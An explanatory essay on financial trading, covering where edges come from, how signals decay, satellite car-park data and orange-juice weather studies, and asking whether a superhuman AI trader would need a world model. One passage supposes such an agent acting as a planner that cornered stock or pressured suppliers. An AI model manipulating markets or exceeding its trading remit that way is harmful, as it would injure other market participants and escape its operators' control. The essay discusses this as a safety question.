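# Financial trading and the breadth of information: what gives traders an edge, and what a superhuman trading agent would need to know

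## Why information earns money in markets, and why each source stops paying

Financial trading is buying and selling shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and contracts based on them for profit. Some traders hold what they buy for years, while others hold it for less than a second and let a computer make each decision. All of them need an edge, which is an expected profit per trade, before costs, from knowing or doing something that others do not. Economists and traders have long argued about where edges come from and why they fade. The question now has practical importance because trading firms train their own large AI systems, and the answer bears on what a superhuman trading agent (a hypothetical AI system that trades better than any person or firm now does) would need to know.

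In a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ron Minsky, co-head of technology at the trading firm Jane Street, called trading "AGI complete". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability, and an AGI-complete problem is one that only a general intelligence could fully solve. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, a newsletter piece about the conversation, quotes him explaining that trading "involves figuring out what things are worth, which means making predictions", and that all the different problems of the world end up influencing those predictions. Blockworks takes the phrase in a milder sense, that a researcher can explore every unsolved problem on the way to AGI by trying to predict prices better. This is easy to accept, because it doesn't require each successful trader to master everything that affects prices.

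The oil market in April 2020 is a good example for Minsky's side of the argument, and he discussed it with his colleague Eric Mannes in a September 2026 episode of Jane Street's podcast, *Signals and Threads*. A crude oil future obliges its holder to take a thousand barrels at Cushing, Oklahoma, in a particular month. That spring the storage tanks at Cushing were filling up and the pandemic had cut demand. On 20 April the contract nearest to expiry settled below zero, which meant holders were paying to get rid of oil. Software that relied on prices being positive broke. A trader who had studied only the contract's past prices had little reason to expect this, while one who knew how full the tanks were had at least a hint.

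Minsky's remark was brief and he left most of the argument unsaid. Spelled out, it might run like this:

1. A trader profits by estimating what a thing is worth more accurately than the market price does.
2. What things are worth depends on facts of every kind: weather, elections, lawsuits, storage tanks.
3. So a trader who lacks some kind of fact will lose to a trader who has it.
4. These facts bear on one another, so one model has to hold them together.
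5. Therefore a superhuman trader must model the whole world.

Minsky vouched for something like the first two steps. The third and fourth are additions, and the conclusion needs both.

The conclusion matters for the control of AI. A chess engine can beat every human and remain harmless away from the board, because it represents only the board. If developers could build a trader the same way, it would be very profitable but could do little except trade. But if the five steps hold, a trader without broad knowledge of the world cannot excel, and competition will push firms to give their trading agents a world model, a single internal representation that connects many parts of the world well enough to predict one from another.

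### One share and a few orders

The order book for a single share shows a way of making money that Step 1 leaves out. An order book is the exchange's live list of offers to buy and sell, with prices and quantities.

| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 200 shares at $99.98 | 100 shares at $100.02 |
| 300 shares at $99.97 | 400 shares at $100.03 |

The spread is the gap between the lowest price a buyer can pay and the highest price a seller can get, here four cents. Anyone who wants 100 shares immediately can buy them for $100.02 each. That purchase uses up the best offer, so the next buyer pays $100.03.

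Suppose the best offers to buy and to sell both belong to a market maker, a firm that quotes both prices and earns the spread. A retired teacher buys 100 shares from it, and a moment later a pension fund sells it 100. The market maker now holds no shares and has gained four dollars. It earned the money by being there when the other two wanted to trade, and it needed no opinion about the company's prospects.

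A third customer has learned that the company has won a contract that makes each share worth $101. She buys 100 shares at $100.02, so the market maker loses $98. Losing money by trading with someone who knows more than you do is called adverse selection. The market maker earns two cents a share, half the spread, from customers with no special knowledge, so it needs 49 trades of that size to make up the loss. It therefore breaks even if one customer in fifty has information like hers. If one in twenty-five does, it has to charge four cents on each side to break even. The spread doubles to eight cents, and customers like the teacher and the pension fund cover the extra losses.

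The market maker in this example needs to know roughly how often customers like her turn up, and it does better if it can recognise their orders as they arrive. It doesn't need to know about the contract. Jane Street trains its interns for this with Figgie, a card game in which four players each hold some private information about what the cards are worth and work out the rest from how the others trade. Mannes described the skill as distinguishing a trade that suits both parties from a disagreement with someone just as clever, in which one of the two is wrong.

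A market maker with a better estimate of a share's worth could post a narrower spread and win more business, which is why Jane Street's models predict a "fair value" even for things the firm may hold for seconds. But contrary to step 3, which said that the ignorant trader loses, an ignorant market maker can stay in business by charging a wider spread, provided that enough of its customers know no more than it does.

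### What prices already contain

A trader can also learn what others know for free by watching the price. The customer with news of the contract buys until the cheap offers run out, the price climbs towards $101, and everyone watching now has some evidence of good news.

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that this process is complete. Eugene Fama, whose 1970 review made it famous, wrote that prices at any time "fully reflect all available information", so nobody can earn excess profit by trading on that information. Economists distinguish versions of the hypothesis by what counts as available: past prices only, all public information, or private information as well. The hypothesis is hard to test because any test also relies on a theory of how much return investors should earn for taking risk. A fund that beats the market may have found alpha, which is return that general market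 movements do not explain, or it may have earned the ordinary return for a risk that the tester's model omits.

Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices revealed everything, nobody could recover the money they spent on gathering information, so nobody would gather it. But then prices would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by starting to gather information.

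They built a small model, with a safe asset and one risky share, to show where this settles. The share's payoff, u, has two parts: θ, which any trader can pay c to observe, and ε, which nobody can foresee. All traders have the same aversion to risk, a. Some pay for θ. The others watch the price, P, and know from experience how it relates to the payoff. The supply of shares also varies at random, which economists call noise. Traders who rely on the price can't see the supply, so a high price may mean good news or just a shortage of shares.

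Traders go on buying the signal for as long as the buyers come out ahead, and each new buyer pushes more of θ into the price. The process stops when both groups expect to do equally well after the cost. In the model, where the random quantities follow normal distributions, that happens when

e^(ac) × √( Var(u | θ) / Var(u | P) ) = 1

Var(u | θ) is the variance of the payoff that remains for a trader who bought the signal, and Var(u | P) is the variance that remains for one who sees only the price. The cost c is best read as money at the end of the period, because the paper's equation for wealth includes interest on it but the final formula does not. The condition implies that Var(u | P) is e^(2ac) times Var(u | θ). If ac is 0.1, this factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22, so a trader who sees only the price faces about 22% more variance than one who bought the signal.

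It helps to attach amounts to this. If a is one-millionth per dollar, ac = 0.1 means a signal that costs $100,000. Suppose also that θ and ε vary equally, so that the signal accounts for half of the payoff's variance, and call the signal buyer's remaining variance 1. A trader who looked at nothing at all would face a variance of 2. One who looks at the price faces 1.22, and so gets 78% of the benefit of a $100,000 signal for nothing. The same arithmetic at other costs, as long as some traders buy the signal and some do not, gives:

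| Risk aversion × cost (ac) | Extra variance for a trader who sees only the price | Share of the signal's benefit that the price gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 98% |

This is why the price comes to reflect a cheap signal. When a signal's cost falls, more traders buy it, and their trading reduces the advantage of owning it to match the new cost. Lower risk aversion has the same effect. If traders are ten times as tolerant of risk, the $100,000 signal gives ac = 0.01, and its owners are only 2% better informed than everyone else.

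In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, adding noise, or random trading, leaves prices exactly as informative as before. The extra noise makes prices less informative at first, but it also makes the signal more profitable, so more people buy it until the two effects cancel. Noise therefore determines how many people can profit from information. Without any noise, the market has no equilibrium if the signal is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it. In real markets the noise comes from people such as the teacher and the pension fund, who trade for reasons of their own. The model's need for noise depends on its assumption that wealth has no effect on how much risk a trader takes. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) assumes instead that richer traders take more risk, and finds that paying for information can then be worthwhile without noise.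 The cost of information has much the same effect as in the original model.

This bears on step 3 because, in equilibrium, a trader without the signal does exactly as well as a trader who has it, after subtracting what the signal cost. Not knowing any one fact is therefore no handicap to a trader who reads the price sensibly. But the model does suggest a better argument for breadth. If one system could learn θ for almost nothing while everyone else still had to pay c, it would keep nearly the whole difference as profit. If it could do the same for oil tanks, lawsuits and harvests, it would earn that profit on each. Breadth would be profitable because it lowered the cost of learning each fact, and the advantage would last until competitors could learn the same facts as cheaply.

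### How a source wears out

Mannes called markets "anti-inductive" because traders often discover patterns and compete them away, whereas an effect in physics remains after physicists discover it. Minsky added that markets pay people to learn about the world but force them to reveal some of what they learn, since they can profit only by trading and their trades move the price.

Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* follows one signal through this process. In its example, a careless seller of a large block of shares usually pushes the price down 1% over a day, after which it recovers. A trader who recognises such sellers starts buying when the price is down 0.5% and holds for a few days, so the dip in the data is now half as deep. A second trader spots the smaller dip and buys when the price is down 0.45%. In time, a careful researcher sees in the records that large, careless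 sales barely move the price, and wrongly concludes that there is no signal. The price barely moves because other traders are already profiting from the signal.

The first trader might foresee this and trade less. Capital Gains gives the example of a trader who can earn $1 million a year with a 50% yearly chance that somebody copies the trade, or $500,000 a year with a 20% chance. If copying ends the profit, the larger trade earns $2 million on average and the smaller one earns $2.5 million. The traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model cannot make this calculation, because each of them takes the price as given. A real firm knows that its own orders move the price, and can trade less to keep some of its information out of the price for a while.

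*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) is the best-known measurement of how returns from a trading pattern shrink after researchers find it. It tracked portfolios built on 97 variables that published research had shown to predict which shares would do better than others. Compared with returns in the original studies' data, average returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

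The two drops have different causes. Researchers who search through enough variables will find some that worked by luck and won't work in new data. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that this can explain, and attribute the other 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Two other findings fit that explanation. The patterns with the highest original returns lost the most, as expected if traders pursue the largest profits. Returns also held up better where shares were hard to trade or carried a lot of company-specific risk, which makes a pattern more expensive to exploit. These trading costs and risks are a form of Grossman and Stiglitz's c. Swedroe, in *Published Results Impact Future Results*, reports a study by Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu which concludes that institutions trading on published patterns help to bring prices to "a more efficient level". The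 remaining 42% is harder to interpret. Some of it may be compensation for risk, and some may cost more to collect than it is worth.

Better analysis wears out as well as better data. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, compares an investor who visits a supplier and discovers strong orders with one whose AI finds a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may profit, but only the first has added a fact. For the second, the gain from extra computing power works out as

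(1/γ) × I(payoff; M | P, s, F)

where γ is aversion to risk, M is what the stronger AI can extract from public records, P is the price, s is the investor's own private clue, F is what a weaker AI would have extracted anyway, and I measures how much M reduces uncertainty about the payoff once the rest is known. Take logarithms in Grossman and Stiglitz's condition and the same expression appears, with the signal in place of M: the most that a trader should pay is the information still missing from the price, divided by aversion to risk. Thinking harder about public data obeys the same economics as buying private data.

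Shimao then trained neural networks to trade with one another in a simulated market. As more investors adopted the stronger network, the benefit of upgrading to it fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's units. In a separate calculation, the precision with which prices revealed private discoveries fell by about 16% once advanced AI had entered and all investors had retrained, because an AI that can already estimate a supplier's orders from public reports responds less to learning them privately. These results come from simulations with three training runs per setting, and the networks kept drifting when they retrained on fresh data. Shimao also found a small effect in the same direction in real records. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings forecasts, adding current market information such as the share price cut the error of a simple model by 0.60% and that of a richer model by 0.14%.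 The richer model gained less because it already captured most of what the price could add.

A superhuman agent's edge would therefore depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was, and would shrink as they caught up. Because each source of information eventually stops making money, a trader has to keep finding new ones to stay ahead. This is a second argument for breadth, and probably a stronger one than step 3. But it doesn't settle where the new sources have to come from. They might come from all over the world, or one after another from the same order book.

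Capital Gains argues that to "solve" the market, a system would have to work out what prices would have done if a thousand other participants had not already traded on their own findings, and then predict how those participants will behave when their strategies perform badly. Such a system would need a deep model of other traders, but it might need to know very little about oil, for example.

### Three things that "wide" can mean

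Part of the trouble with step 5 is that "model the whole world" covers several different machines.

A trading system can draw on a wide range of data sources. A firm might subscribe to a hundred datasets, on card payments, shipping, weather and so on, build a small separate model for each, and add up the models' forecasts. Such a system uses facts from all over the world, but each model uses only its own dataset, so no part of the system connects the weather to shipping.

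A firm can also be wide in the sense of having one world model that joins its sources together. This matters when the meaning of one fact depends on another. Rising copper stocks may be bad news for the copper price in most months, but irrelevant when a port strike has trapped the metal in warehouses. Adding a forecast based on stocks to one based on strikes can't capture this, because the effect of stocks depends on whether there is a strike. Step 4 of the argument is that trading profits depend on many such combinations across distant fields. If profits come mostly from effects that can be added together, step 4 fails, however many datasets the firm buys.

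The widest machine would be a planner that acts on the world. Besides forecasting prices, it would use its knowledge to change what things are worth or what others believe about them. It might time an announcement, corner a warehouse's stock, or talk a supplier into a delay. Minsky's argument concerns prediction, so it doesn't imply that trading requires such a planner. But a system with a good enough world model would have much of what the planner needs, so it matters for safety whether profitable trading requires the joined-up kind of width or only the first kind.

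This should be judged from evidence about actual trading profits, and four questions matter in each case. Did the information come from the exchange itself, a company's accounts, or somewhere out in the world? Over what horizon did it make money, meaning how far ahead did the forecast look and roughly how long did the trader hold the position? If a forecast is good for only a millisecond, a large model has no time to reason. What was the strategy's capacity, meaning how much money could it use before the trader's own orders moved the price enough to eliminate the edge? A method that works with ten million dollars but fails with ten billion limits how much a superhuman version could earn. Finally, did one model have to combine the information, or would separate narrow models, added together, have made the same money?

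## Satellite photographs of shops' car parks

A listed American retailer reports its results once a quarter, and its share price often jumps that day. Anyone who could estimate the quarter's sales beforehand could profit from the jump. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how his stores were doing. In 2011 RS Metrics began selling investors daily car counts from satellite photographs. Traders call such information alternative data, because it comes from neither an exchange nor a company's accounts.

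Satellite photographs of car parks look like good evidence that a trader must know about the whole world, since nobody can work out from an order book how full Walmart's car parks are. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2024) uses RS Metrics' car counts for 44 large retailers from 2011 to 2017, with 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 stores.

### From photograph to forecast

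Katona and colleagues explain that the satellites orbit at about 700 kilometres and pass over each place at roughly the same local time every day, between late morning and early afternoon for most of the United States. The images show details half a metre across, enough to tell whether a parking space has a car in it. Software counts the cars and human analysts check the counts. For each store, RS Metrics marks out the spaces that customers most probably use and keeps that boundary fixed, so that counts from different dates cover the same area.

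At 11:03 on 19 September 2016, cars filled 146 of the 540 spaces at the Target store in Richmond, California. A single photograph gives very little information. Katona and colleagues averaged each store's counts over the quarter, then added up the averages for the 1,210 Target stores photographed both in that quarter and in the same quarter of 2015. Cars filled 26.37% of the spaces, down 2.1% from 26.94% a year earlier. Comparing the same quarter in each year removes Christmas and other seasonal effects, and using the same stores keeps newly opened ones from counting as growth.

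The next step is to forecast how fast sales grew at the retailer's existing stores. Katona and colleagues fitted a linear equation to 650 quarterly reports:

sales growth = α + β₁ × (change in fill rate) + β₂ × (last quarter's sales growth) + β₃ × (share's return during the quarter)

They included the last two terms to test whether the car counts add anything to what an investor could look up for free, and found that they do. When the change in a retailer's fill rate was one standard deviation (4.9 percentage points) higher, its sales growth was 0.8 points higher, with or without allowing for the share's return. But when last quarter's sales growth was one standard deviation higher, this quarter's growth was about 3.9 points higher, nearly five times as much. The photographs therefore make a small correction to a forecast that anyone could make from published figures. They are more useful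 when the news is bad, because a fall in the fill rate has about three times the effect on sales growth of an equal rise.

Target's 2.1% fall was about 0.3 standard deviations below the sample's average change. That lowers the equation's forecast of Target's sales growth by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### What the trade earned

To turn the forecasts into trades, Katona and colleagues ranked the retailers by the change in their fill rates. Their strategy buys the top quarter and sells the bottom quarter short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. It holds both positions for three days, centred on the day of the results. The retailers with fuller car parks beat shares of similar size and valuation by 1.66%, and the ones with emptier car parks trailed by 3.10%. A trader who held both positions would have gained 4.76%, or 4.73% after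 paying to borrow the shares. The calculation leaves out the spread and the trader's own price impact, so a real fund would have kept less. Target's fall in 2016 would probably not have led to a trade, since the cutoff for the bottom quarter across the whole sample was a fall of 3.4%.

By a rough calculation, the method could pay for a small team at a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for wealthy clients and institutions), but it couldn't support a large trading firm. The strategy takes a position in about half of the 650 reports, or some 46 a year, and gains 2.38% on the average position. Katona and colleagues put the price of the data at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If a fund paid $500,000, it would have to put about $450,000 into every position to recover the subscription, before it paid anyone to analyse the data. That excludes nearly all individual investors. A fund that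 wanted to earn a billion dollars a year this way would need about $900 million in each position, but the median retailer in the sample was worth only about $7 billion when coverage began. Selling an eighth of a company short within a few days would push the price down far enough to wipe out the fund's profit.

### Who was on the other side

The trade could work only if prices did not already reflect the news, and mostly they did not. In the ten days before the results, share prices in both groups moved little and trading volume was normal. But in the last five trading days, the number of shares on loan to short sellers rose sharply for the retailers with emptier car parks, while it hardly changed for the others. Individual investors were net buyers of the retailers with emptier car parks over those days.

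To test whether the satellite data had caused this, Katona and colleagues compared each covered retailer with competitors of similar size that RS Metrics did not cover, before and after coverage began. This comparison cancels out changes that affect all retailers alike. After coverage began, short sellers became better at anticipating bad results, and individuals' buying became a less reliable sign of good ones. A one-standard-deviation rise in shares on loan before the results went with an announcement return 2.4% lower at the covered retailers than at their competitors. The same rise in net buying by individuals went with a return 2.6% lower.

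The finding about individuals is the weaker of the two. Katona and colleagues had to infer which trades came from individuals by looking for prices just above or below a whole cent, and a later trading experiment found that this method misses 65% of individuals' trades. They got similar results with another way of classifying trades, and they don't claim that the short sellers gained what individuals lost. The comparison itself also has a problem, because RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover and traders may have had other alternative data on the competitors.

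Trading the shares also became more expensive in the weeks before results. The spread that traders actually paid rose by 19% of its average, and price impact by 29%. The increases were largest for smaller, younger and more volatile retailers. This is the adverse selection described earlier, and the better-informed customers here are the subscribers to the satellite data.

Prices were slow to catch up. Averaged over the years after coverage began, they did not absorb the news any sooner, but from the third year clearly more of the price movement came before the results and less on the day. One reason for the delay is that short selling was a small part of all trading in these shares, so other people's orders hid it. The public could see total short positions only twice a month, and only some time afterwards. The 4.76% is an average over seven years, so if prices were catching up, the trade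 probably earned less towards the end.

### The fund managers who knew the shops

Mutual funds, which pool the savings of ordinary investors, also lost something when the photographs arrived. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, followed 3,962 actively managed American funds from 2009 to 2020, a period in which RS Metrics began covering 48 retailers. They scored each fund on each share it held:

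picking = (share's weight in the fund − its weight in the market) × (share's return − β × market's return)

Here β, or beta, measures how strongly the share moves with the market as a whole. Suppose a fund has 3% of its money in a retailer that makes up 1% of the market. If the share's return is 10 percentage points higher than its beta predicts, the fund scores 0.2 percentage points, and if it is 10 points lower, the fund scores minus 0.2.

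Before RS Metrics began covering certain retailers, funds scored better on those retailers than on other shares. After coverage began, their score on the covered retailers over a one-year horizon fell by 0.11 points, nearly a third of a standard deviation, which cancelled roughly all of that advantage. The fall came within about a year, and the score had not recovered after four years. The comparison was with the same funds' scores on other shares, so a general decline in a fund's abilities can't explain the result.

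The loss varied widely between funds. Funds that specialised in the retailers' industries lost 10 to 20 times as much as other funds. Funds in the same metropolitan area as a retailer's headquarters or its largest group of car parks lost four to five times as much. Funds whose picks in a share had been good before coverage began lost more than twice the average, while those whose picks had been bad had no measurable loss. Funds whose prospectuses described quantitative methods lost less than the rest. Bonelli and Foucault couldn't see which funds had bought the data, and their sample contains no hedge funds, so they measured the losers much better than the winners.

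This makes sense if the local manager's advantage came from much the same information as a car count. An earlier study by Kang and colleagues found that institutional investors traded profitably on what was happening at stores near them. A manager in Minneapolis might have noticed that the local Target was quiet. Subscribers to the satellite data had car counts for more than a thousand Targets, and once they traded on those counts, the price already reflected what the manager had seen.

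Bonelli and Foucault set out a second possibility, in which satellite images and fund managers' own information cover different things. The images might show how many people are shopping this quarter, while a manager knows whether a new product line will succeed. Subscribers' trading would then put the shopping figures into the price. With that source of uncertainty removed, the manager could bet more heavily on the new line and might earn more than before. The data went against this possibility for car parks, though other kinds of data might have different effects. Dugast and Foucault (2025), in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance*, reach a more general result in a theoretical model: more data always makes prices more informative, and for that reason it can lower fund managers' average performance.

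The second possibility matters for step 4 of the argument in the previous section, the claim that related facts have to be in one model. The product expert in this story benefits from the car counts without seeing them, because the price reflects them. Two traders who each know one thing can together bring the price close to where a single trader who knew both would have put it.

The number of funds holding a covered share fell by about 20%, or 11 funds for an average share. The number holding uncovered shares in the same industry or area rose by about 10%, so at least some managers seem to have taken their expertise to shares where they didn't have to compete with satellite data. Bonelli and Foucault also found that the covered retailers' share prices became more informative ahead of results. Their sample runs three years longer than that of Katona and colleagues, which is consistent with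 the effect being slow to appear.

### Cars against card payments

Mannes, who helps to lead Jane Street's alternative data team, sees little value in car parks as a source. He said on Signals and Threads that the photographs are noisy and that there may be few of them for each store in a given week. He added that about 20% of Walmart's sales are online, that car parks don't help to track shoppers in New York City, and that the number of people who visit a store is different from how much they spend.

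The complaint about noise is correct, since the file that Katona and colleagues used works out at about 70 days of counts per store over up to seven years. But it is not very damaging, because random errors shrink when averaged over many stores. Suppose RS Metrics photographs 1,210 stores five times each in a quarter, and each count is off by 50% at random. The average is then off by only about 0.6%, and a comparison between two years by about 0.9%, which is small enough for Target's fall of 2.1% to show up.

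Online shopping is a worse problem because it affects every store at once, so averaging doesn't help. If a retailer's total sales stay the same while the online share rises from 17% to 20%, its sales in stores fall by 3.6%. If the number of cars falls by as much, the retailer lands in the bottom quarter and the strategy sells it short, although its total sales haven't fallen. Comparing with the previous year removes the effect of online sales only if their share stays constant. Katona and colleagues' data end in 2017, so their result doesn't show how the trade would do today.

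Mannes arrived at his preferred source, card spending data, by asking who knows what people spend at Walmart. Walmart knows, but doesn't report it until the end of the quarter. Its customers know, but asking them one by one would take too long. Their banks, the card networks and the companies that run card programmes for credit unions (member-owned banks) also know, and some of them will sell anonymous or aggregated figures. A trader can buy data on the spending of a panel of cards, which is a much more direct measure of sales than a count of parked cars.

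The panel has its own faults. Credit union members may shop differently from holders of an expensive travel card, and neither group resembles the whole country. The cards in the panel also change. If 10,000 cards spent $500,000 at a retailer last year and 12,000 cards spent $570,000 this year, total spending is up 14%, but spending per card has fallen 5%, from $50 to $47.50. The fall is the better guide to the retailer's sales if the new members are like the old ones, but if they are mostly students, it may reflect only the change in membership.

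Mannes also described what happens when a data seller corrects mistakes in its past records. A firm deciding whether to subscribe will want to test the data on past trades. If it uses the corrected records, the results show how it would have done with information that nobody had at the time. Mannes compared this error, called look-ahead bias, to trading with a time machine. Jane Street therefore keeps every file along with the time it arrived. Academic tests could have the same problem, since researchers often receive years of history in one delivery.

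A better source doesn't have to make an older one wrong in order to displace it. Suppose a trader's forecast of a retailer's sales growth, without any alternative data, is typically off by 3 percentage points. Car counts measure the growth with an error of 4 points and card payments with an error of 1.5, and the errors are independent. For normally distributed errors, the combined error σ follows from

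1/σ² = 1/3² + 1/4² + 1/1.5²

with a term left out for any source the trader lacks. These inputs are invented, but they show the pattern.

| Data the trader has | Typical error of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 3.00 points |
| Car counts only | 2.40 points |
| Card payments only | 1.34 points |
| Both | 1.27 points |

Car counts reduce the error by 0.60 points for a trader who has nothing else, and by 0.07 for one who already has card payment data. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the value of a signal depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the errors with and without it, so the counts are worth only about a quarter as much to the second trader. If both pay the same for the subscription, the second trader may well cancel. The counts would lose more value as other people's trades brought the card data into the price.

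Some data sources are more useful together. RS Metrics' competitor Orbital Insight began selling its own car counts in 2015, and Katona and colleagues found that a trader using both companies' counts could have made larger profits than with one. Combining two counts of the same car parks improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel.

### How much of the world the method needs

The car-park trade uses information from outside the market, has a horizon of about three days, and could absorb only a modest amount of money. It also requires little knowledge of the world. Recognising a car in a photograph is a narrow task, and the forecast is a linear equation with a few terms that predicts sales growth for one kind of company. The equation has no term for why people stopped coming, and the 4.76% did not depend on one. Combining car counts with card payments requires only a weighted average,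 so separate narrow models would do it as well as a single model that handled both.

A system with a world model of retailing could plausibly earn more from the photographs than a linear equation would, but the gain may be small. The system might recognise that a car park was empty because of roadworks, or that a retailer was moving its customers online. However, a trader could largely correct the error caused by online shopping by adding an estimate of the share of sales made online to the equation, without needing to understand why people shop at home.

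Broad knowledge mattered more for finding the data. Somebody had to realise that satellite photographs could be used to count customers, just as others realised that they could be used to [measure the oil in a storage tank](#), and Mannes needed to know how card payments work before he could think of asking a credit union's supplier for its records. Managers expect to keep looking for new data. In *Alternative data goes mainstream as fund managers adapt*, Mitra (2025) reported a survey in which 86% of respondents planned to use more alternative data over the next two years, though the two data platforms that ran it, Exabel and BattleFin, have an interest in the answer. A trading agent could manage without this general knowledge if people gave it finished files, but it would need a good deal of it if it had to replace its own sources as they lost their value.

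## Orange juice, oil tanks and tankers: trading on data about physical goods

Frozen orange juice is simpler than a retailer, whose sales depend on thousands of shops, fashion, wages and much else. In the early 1980s more than 98% of American production came from central Florida, around Orlando, and a few freezing nights there could ruin much of a year's crop. A trader with a good forecast of Orlando's temperature would seem to have most of what matters, so if narrow knowledge is ever enough for trading, it should be enough here.

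### One crop and one thermometer

Roll (1984), in *Orange Juice and Weather*, found that price changes in frozen orange juice concentrate futures were related to errors in the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts for central Florida. He chose this market because weather affects the price of juice but is not affected by it.

Vaughan Williams, in *Can orange juice help forecast the weather?*, explains how a forecaster could use this. If juice futures close higher than they opened, traders probably expect a colder night and a smaller crop, so the forecaster should lower the official temperature forecast a little. If they close lower, the forecaster should raise it. Roll told a Florida newspaper in 1983 that the traders "have their own meteorologists" and more reason than the Weather Service to get the temperature right. In 1981, when the temperature fell into the 20s Fahrenheit on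 four nights in a row, juice futures rose 40%.

The relation was weak, however. In *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?* (working paper 2003, published 2007), Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues put Roll's R², the share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for, at between 1% and 4%. Even at 4%, using the juice price to correct every official forecast would have cut the typical error by only about 2%.

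Roll also found no link between forecast errors and later price changes. The price had already moved by the time the actual temperature was known, as the efficient market hypothesis predicts. To profit, a trader had to forecast the temperature better than the other traders' meteorologists did.

The weather explained little of the price's movement, which puzzled economists. Roll found no clear effect from rainfall. When he combined a measure of freezing with seven other variables, including exchange rates, oil prices and share returns, he reached an R² of only 6.7%. He concluded that there was "a large amount of inexplicable price volatility". Economists who doubted that markets are rational cited this for years, asking what juice prices followed if not the weather in Florida.

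### The coldest 1% of days

Boudoukh and colleagues thought the problem was the use of a linear equation, in which an unexpected drop of ten degrees matters as much at 70°F as at 35°F. Oranges are unharmed if a December day is 50°F instead of 80°F, but a drop from 30°F to 25°F can destroy them. The damage also accelerates as the temperature falls, from fairly mild at 30°F or 31°F to severe between 27°F and 29°F. Far below that, another degree makes little difference because the fruit is already lost.

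The price can also move when a forecast proves correct, and a method that looks only at forecast errors will miss that move. In a ten-year sample, a freeze followed only 43.75% of the Weather Service's forecasts of 32°F or lower. If juice is worth $1.00 a pound when the crop survives and $1.40 when it freezes, those odds imply that a pound should sell for about $1.175 the evening before. If the temperature then falls to exactly the forecast figure, the price jumps 19% even though the forecast error is zero.

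The exchange complicated matters further by capping how far the price could move in a day. After a bad freeze the price might hit the cap four days in a row, so Boudoukh and colleagues added such days together and counted them as one. Then they fitted

price change = α + β₁ × D + β₂ × D²

where D is the number of degrees by which the night's lowest temperature fell below 32°F, and is zero on warmer nights. Their data ran from 1967 to 1998. In each winter they used the days up to and including the first freeze, since a second freeze may find little left to damage.

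| Equation and the days it covers | Share of price movement explained |
|---|---|
| Roll: errors in temperature forecasts | 1–4% |
| Roll: freezing plus seven other variables | 6.7% |
| Boudoukh and colleagues: D and D², all year | 16% |
| The same, winter days up to the first freeze | 33% |
| The same, only days with a low of 35°F or less | about 50% |
| The same cold days, with forecast errors added | about 65% |

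A straight line fitted to the same winter days explained 1.5% of the variation, so most of the improvement came from the shape of the equation. The 16%, 33% and 50% all describe the same relation. On the 77 coldest days, the standard deviation of the price change was 11.8%, against about 2% on other winter days. Those 77 days were 1% of the sample but contained about a third of all the variation, so explaining half of the variation on those days explains about 16% of the total.

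Singling out the cold days is fair because Boudoukh and colleagues selected them by temperature, not by how much the price moved. The 65% figure is less certain because it extrapolates from ten years of forecasts to the whole period, and because the estimated effect had the wrong sign for freezes that the Weather Service had failed to predict.

If temperature explains half the variation on the coldest days, the typical unexplained move on those days is still about 8%. On an ordinary winter day, all news combined moved juice prices by about 2%. So most of what remains unexplained on cold days probably concerns the freeze itself, and a trader would mostly need to know more about oranges to predict it. Boudoukh and colleagues suggest it may depend on how many hours the frost lasted, how much fruit growers had already picked, whether earlier freezes had weakened the trees and how easily Brazilian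 juice could replace the loss. They tried to measure the hours of frost, but had too few freezes to detect an effect.

### The rest of the year

Prices also tend to move a lot on the day each October when the US Department of Agriculture publishes its first forecast of the season's crop. The standard deviation of the price change on that day was 9.3%. Together, the October forecast days and the freezing days made up 1.5% of the sample but accounted for 41% of the variation.

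The other 59% is spread over the rest of the year and has many causes. Boudoukh and colleagues found 384 articles on juice futures in the *Wall Street Journal* between 1984 and 1998, and fewer than a third were about weather. About 15% were about Brazil, where the danger is drought rather than frost and where tariffs and delayed shipments also affect how much juice reaches the United States. The price varied more than three times as much on days with a story about Brazil as on days without news. This is loose evidence, since a reporter who sees a price jump will look for a story to explain it.

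Several causes can move orange juice futures on the same day. On a Friday in January 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Orange Juice Futures Rise; Gold, Silver Also Advance*, forecasts of cold weather in Florida started a rush to buy in the morning. Later that morning a freeze began to look unlikely, but rumours that Brazilian processors were about to charge more kept the price up, so a trader who knew only about the weather would have sold too early.

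Boudoukh and colleagues suggest that a complete model that included demand, storage and Brazil might explain the great majority of the movement. They have not shown this, and they say that building such a model may be impossible.

A trader doesn't need to explain the other 59%, though. In step 3 of the opening argument, the less informed trader loses, but a weather specialist can avoid this by holding juice only on evenings when frost is possible. News from Brazil may still arrive on those evenings, but over many evenings it should help about as often as it hurts, and its effect will usually be small compared with that of a freeze.

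The specialist's main difficulty is that chances to trade are rare. The 77 cold days average two or three per winter, and six of the 31 winters had no freezing night. Waiting until the freeze has happened doesn't work, because few holders will sell once the price has hit its daily cap. The method also needs updating, because Florida's growers gradually moved their groves south over the period and Orlando's temperature became a worse guide to the crop. Noticing this took some knowledge of orange growing.

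### Reading a tank from its shadow

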